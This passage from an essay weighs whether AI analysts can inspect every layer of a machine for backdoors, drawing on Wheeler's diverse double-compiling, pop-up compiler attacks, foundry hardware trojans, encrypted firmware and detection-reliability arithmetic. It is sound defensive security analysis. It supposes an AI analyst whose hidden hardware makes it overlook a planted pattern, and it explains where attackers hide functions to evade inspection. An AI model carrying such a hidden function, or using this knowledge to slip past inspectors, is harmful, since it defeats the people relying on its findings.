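One argument for the opposite case, that some part of every modern machine will stay unread, is the trust regress from Thompson's lecture. An AI analyst runs on graphics processors and servers that nobody has fully inspected, and a hidden function in them could make it overlook a particular pattern. Applying the regress to AI analysts is a reconstruction, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* makes a similar argument about chips. If a designer adds a circuit to detect alterations, a dishonest manufacturer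 can alter that circuit too.

The best reply is in Wheeler's (2009) dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which developed the countermeasure to Thompson's attack. In its general form, the method also needs the source code of the suspect compiler's parent, the compiler that supposedly produced it. The inspector compiles the parent's source code with the unrelated second compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The output should match the suspect compiler bit for bit.

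The recompiled parent has different machine code from the original because a different compiler produced it. But both come from the same source code, so they should turn the same input into the same output. A hidden rule that is not in the source code would normally make their outputs differ.

Wheeler tried this on two Lisp compilers, one of which contained a working version of the attack. The comparison exposed the altered compiler, and the differences pointed to code that looked for a login program. He then tested GCC's C compiler, which most Linux systems use, using an Intel compiler as the second one. The results eventually matched exactly.

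Reaching that match took a lot of work because of harmless differences. GCC's build process reused an old copy of one library instead of rebuilding it, contrary to its documentation. In an earlier test with a small compiler called tcc, part of the mismatch came from two unused bytes in a stored number. An attempt to reproduce Fedora's version of GCC failed because the project had not recorded enough about its build process. The British inspectors had similar trouble with Huawei.

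The method favours the defender because the attacker has to guess which second compiler the inspector will use. An inspector can use several, or write one and keep it secret. But Wheeler compares a successful result to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, since the second compiler might contain the same attack. As with binary equivalence, someone still has to read the source code.

Wheeler argues that the method can cover all the software on a machine, including boot software and microcode, if the source code is available. Intel and AMD do not publish the source code for their microcode. Wheeler also suggests that trusted organisations could apply the method and publish fingerprints of the programs that pass. They could do this even for a company's secret source code, but outsiders would then learn only that the program matches the source code.

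Inspectors could use AI analysts from several developers, running on hardware from several makers. Comparing their conclusions is harder than comparing compilers, because two honest analysts can describe the same program differently. A machine-checked proof avoids this problem. Each party can run a small proof checker on simple computers it chooses, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. But a statement such as "no backdoor found" can't be checked this way unless the analyst turns it into a theorem.

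### Updates during the inspection

The cases suggest a second argument for permanent gaps, which is that software changes while people are reading it. If an inspection takes ten weeks and a new version appears every six, each version is replaced before the inspectors finish reading it.

Inspectors can read only the changes in each new version. This would greatly reduce the work, since Linux grows by less than 1% from one version to the next, although developers also rewrite some existing lines. But inspectors could miss an attack if they skipped a version. Wheeler describes a "pop-up attack", in which someone adds malicious code to the second version of a compiler's source and removes it from the third. If the developers use the second version to compile the third, the attack can survive in the compiled program, and an inspector who compares only the first and third versions of the source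 will find nothing wrong.

Wheeler's remedy is to repeat the double compilation for every release before anyone uses it as a compiler. If that takes too many resources, he recommends checking at unpredictable times.

Owners can also stop installing updates until the inspection is over. This suits a device that measures warheads and has no network connection, but it is riskier for an ordinary server. Someone who had frozen a server's boot firmware in September 2026 would have kept the EDK II flaw, and The Hacker News reported in December that corrected firmware was still arriving one model at a time. A faster analyst would help by shortening the freeze.

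### Differences between individual chips

A third argument is that inspecting one chip does not show that the next is free of tampering. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* makes this argument about foundries that alter only part of a batch. It adds that a buyer who distrusts the whole foundry has no known-good chip to use as a reference. Wheeler likewise warns that a successful test of one chip provides no information about another, even if a factory made both at the same time.

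The layout is not always a perfect reference either. According to Wheeler, factories may adjust a chip's layout or wiring for technical reasons, and contracts can bar the designers from seeing the changes. Even an honest designer may therefore not know exactly what the silicon should look like. Chips also have small defects, so a very strict comparison would raise many false alarms.

Dorschel and colleagues write that "no practical defenses are feasible" against an attacker with essentially unlimited control over manufacturing. They therefore studied a weaker attacker, who can only swap one standard cell for another.

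One reply is to examine each chip without destroying it. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* proposes imaging a chip's magnetic field with a special microscope and using software to find unusual images, without a known-good chip for comparison. The experiments used FPGAs as stand-ins for altered chips, so they are only indirect evidence about finished processors. Infrared inspection also leaves the chip intact, but it does not show individual gates.

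Buyers can also make a targeted attack harder by picking their chips at random, though this argument too is a reconstruction. If a foundry alters 10 chips out of 10,000 and a buyer picks 100 at random, the buyer has only about a 10% chance of receiving an altered one. The foundry would have to alter many more to be confident of reaching that buyer, and inspectors who destroy a random sample would then be more likely to find one. This does not help buyers who order directly from the foundry in small numbers.

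### Keys and read-only code

The last argument for permanent gaps concerns material that a chip can use but that nobody is supposed to extract, such as secret keys and boot code in read-only memory. This argument is also a reconstruction, because no author in the cases above makes it in general form.

People have already extracted some read-only code. The Bochum group photographed microcode in AMD chips, and the Positive Technologies team copied Intel's boot code through software flaws. The work is getting harder because newer chips have smaller features and fewer known flaws, but nothing suggests that it is impossible in principle. Photographing the memory destroys the chip, so this method can't rule out differences between that chip and the ones still in use.

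An inspector often does not need to know a key's value. If the circuit is known, a proof can show that it uses the key only to decrypt firmware, whatever the key is. But the inspector would still not know what the encrypted firmware does or who else has the key, and both matter. AMD's microcode key, for instance, was an example from a public document, and a proof covering every possible key would not have revealed that.

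The manufacturer could make the firmware readable by publishing it without encryption, and signatures would still keep altered versions off the chip. No inspection of a machine can show whether someone else has a copy of the key, because a copy on another computer leaves no trace in the chip.

### A hundred components at 99% reliability

Even an analyst with access to every layer would make mistakes. Suppose a machine has 100 components and the analyst judges each one correctly with a probability of 99%. If the errors are independent, the chance of judging all of them correctly is

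0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The analyst would therefore make at least one mistake on about 63% of such machines.

If an attacker has altered exactly one component, the analyst would miss it 1% of the time, not 63%, because only a wrong judgement of that component would let it escape. The other mistakes are false alarms about clean components, on average about one per machine. The analyst would typically report two suspicious components, one altered and one clean, which is few enough for an inspector to examine again.

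The 1% figure applies to checking whether someone has planted a function in a single component. The 37% figure applies to full inspection, which requires a correct account of every component. To have a 99% chance of getting all 100 right, the analyst would need to be about 99.99% reliable on each.

A second analyst whose errors are independent of the first's would reduce the chance of missing the planted function to one in 10,000, if the inspector followed up everything either analyst reported. False alarms would roughly double. If the two analysts tend to make the same mistakes, the second would help much less.

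An average can also mislead, because an attacker can choose where to hide a function. Suppose the analyst is 99.9% reliable on 90 of 100 components and 90% reliable on the other ten. The average is about 98.9%, but an attacker who knows which ten these are will use one of them and escape detection 10% of the time. If one component is an encrypted boot loader that nobody can read, the attacker can hide the function there, and the analyst's reliability on the other 99 makes no difference.
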